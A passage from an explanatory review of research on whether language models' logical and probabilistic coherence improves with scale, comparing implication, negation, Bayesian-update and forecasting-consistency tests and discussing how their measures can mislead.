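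In the first two families, then, much of the decline seems to come from a test that gives small models better scores for not knowing the premise. Llama 3 fits the "dog" explanation better, since its average probability for the specific word hardly changed (from 0.73 to 0.70) while that for the broader word fell from 0.66 to 0.50. But those numbers would look the same if the larger model were really less likely to accept the broader claim. Comparing the predictions with word frequencies in the training text, as Izzo did for Pythia, could help decide between the two explanations, but Richardson and colleagues did not do this.

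The negation results are harder to explain away. A model passes a negation item only if it accepts a word such as "dog" after exactly one of "A Golden Retriever is a" and "A Golden Retriever is not a". In about 80% of cases, the models accepted the word after both or neither. The format may account for some of these failures, because "dog" could be part of a longer sentence such as "A Golden Retriever is not a dog for small apartments." People also probably seldom write what a golden retriever is not, so the loss would rarely depend on predictions for the negated sentence.

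Some of the other results depend on how the probabilities are converted. Richardson and colleagues tried two alternatives, one using the entropy of all tokens and the other a simple count of the most probable ones. Implication scores still fell with size, and negation scores stayed low. But the largest Gemma model's score on exclusive places rose from 23.8% to 44.4% with the first alternative and to 59.4% with the second. Scores on exclusive categories rose with size in all three families under both alternatives. In Qwen3, they rose from 56.6% to 78.0% under the first. Larger models may therefore be better at keeping incompatible categories apart, even though the main table shows little evidence of this.

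### Both trends in the same models

Both studies tested the pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the disagreement between their results can't be due to the choice of models. From the 1B to the 8B model, the Bayesian coherence coefficient rose from 0.658 to 0.739, while the pass rate on implication fell from 68.7% to 50.0% and the pass rate on negation stayed at about 23%.

A model's updates can correlate strongly with those Bayes' theorem requires even when none of them is right. If a model always updated exactly half as far as the theorem requires, the correlation coefficient would be 1. The coefficient measures whether stronger evidence tends to produce larger updates, so it can rise while the model still breaks particular rules.

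The studies also treat word frequency differently. Suppose people write one answer ten times as often as another, whatever the evidence. The first answer is then more probable both before and after the evidence, but Imran and colleagues subtract one value from the other, so the preference cancels out. The preference fully affects the implication test, because "dog" and "mammal" must each be probable enough to count as acceptable. Models that predict text better can therefore improve on the first measure and get worse on the second.

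Finally, the tests use different kinds of sentences. Text often mentions authors and the qualities of their work together, in either order, so a model has many chances to learn the association during training. The negation test requires a model to reverse its answer because of one short word.

### The 2023 forecasting tests

An earlier study, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), found that some kinds of coherence improve more than others. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasts of future events, which can contradict one another even when nobody yet knows the right answers. Both models had been trained further after pretraining and wrote out their reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

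The table shows how often the models violated each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

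GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on the first three rules. On Bayes' rule it did only slightly better, and it did worse when sampling was more random, violating the rule in 74.5% of cases compared with 64.7% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Imran and colleagues dispute what this implies about scale. They reject the reversal curse as the explanation because it should have spoiled their own results too. They suspect the cause is how Fluri and colleagues measured errors. A measure based on the size of an error favors vague models, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have no error. A more capable model makes more definite predictions, so its errors can be larger.

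This criticism of the measure is fair, because a model that answered 0.5 to every question in the forecasting test would satisfy Bayes' rule perfectly. But nobody has shown that GPT-4's forecasts were more definite in the relevant cases. Imran and colleagues' own coefficient also has the opposite weakness, since it does not detect updates that are consistently too small.

The Bayes' rule test was also stricter than the others. Its violation score was

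$$\sqrt{\bigl|P(A\mid B)\,P(B)-P(B\mid A)\,P(A)\bigr|},$$

so a difference of just over 0.04 between the two products was enough to exceed 0.2. If a model gave three of the probabilities as 0.5 and the fourth as 0.6, it would fail. For an event and its negation, by contrast, an error of 0.1 in one forecast would be well within the limit. And there were only 51 sets of questions, so GPT-4 had five fewer violations than GPT-3.5-turbo in one setting and five more in the other. The data are too thin to show that Bayesian coherence fails to improve with scale, or that it improves.

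Another experiment by Fluri and colleagues gives better evidence that coherence isn't a single skill. They told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those for reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Similarly, Calanzone and colleagues found that a model became less consistent on one logical rule after they trained it on another.

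Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. It sometimes gave very different evaluations of the same position when the board was rotated. Letting a version of the program search eight times as many positions made it stronger and made inconsistencies between its evaluations before and after its own recommended move 3 to 6.6 times rarer, but did not eliminate them.

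### Stable answers and correct answers

In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (August 2026), Wu, Jiang and Aragam examined whether a model's consistent answers are also more likely to be right. They sampled 30 answers to each question, then 30 more with an on-topic but uninformative sentence added before the question. For example, before the question of which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added a sentence saying that an artist might release an EP in any year. Their score for cross-contextual consistency is 1 minus a measure of how far the distribution of answers shifted.

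The study covered 16 instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks and another ten on one of those benchmarks. The added sentences did not systematically raise or lower accuracy, but answers that stayed the same were more likely to be correct. On a set of arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one 91.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 82.3% for short factual questions but only 59.7% for high-school statistics.

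Repeating the same prompt, which measures only the variation between samples, was less informative than comparing separate contexts on all six benchmarks. Its figures were 86.1% for arithmetic and 79.2% for factual questions. The difference is modest, but it suggests that comparing contexts reveals some errors that repeated sampling misses.

On some questions, especially in statistics, the models gave the same wrong answer regardless of the added sentence, so consistency on these questions is not evidence that an answer is true. Wu and colleagues suggest that the questions trigger misconceptions that many models share.

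The link between stability and correctness may come from the training text. If many documents give the same correct answer in different settings, next-token training rewards that answer in each of them, and the model becomes both accurate and stable. If the answer is rare, the model's output is a guess, and a small change in the prompt may change it. This is a conjecture, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how often the answers occurred in training, and all the models in their main comparison had further training after pretraining.

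Consistency scores generally predicted correctness better for larger Llama and Mistral models than for smaller ones. But even the strongest models in the study sometimes changed their answers because of an irrelevant sentence.

### What to expect from larger pretrained models

These results fit the view that pretraining improves coherence where predicting the training text often depends on a shared correct answer. The rise in the Bayesian coherence coefficient would be expected if writers tend to associate the same authors with the same qualities, whether they mention the author or the quality first.

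There is no such assurance for rare contexts, where the bound linking loss to disagreement allows almost any contradiction, or for contexts where people prefer one true statement to another. Scale could still help in these cases through shared parameters, as it did when Huang and colleagues' larger models learned rare tasks better. But the flat negation scores are a reason not to assume it will, since the larger models in that test had up to 44 times as many parameters as the smallest in their family.

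These trends may not hold for much larger models. The biggest pretrained-only model in either study had about 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. The Bayesian coherence coefficient can't keep rising by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in size, because it can't exceed 1. In the Llama 3 family, the share of updates in the right direction rose by less than one percentage point from the smallest model to the largest.

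Only Imran and colleagues tested the effect of longer pretraining, and only in four models from the old Pythia family. All the other comparisons are between finished models. Outside the Pythia family, these models can differ in training text as well as size.

Both studies treat the probability of a word or phrase as the model's confidence in a claim, but a phrase can be improbable because there are many other ways to say the same thing. Richardson and colleagues tested only single-token answers in sentences built from templates. The rate of contradiction also depends heavily on the test. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B rarely met Arcuschin and colleagues' criteria for systematic inconsistency on reversed questions, while the 8-billion-parameter model from the same series failed more than three-quarters of the negation items. The difference in size may explain some of that gap, but the two tests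 also used different tasks, and no study has run both on the same models.
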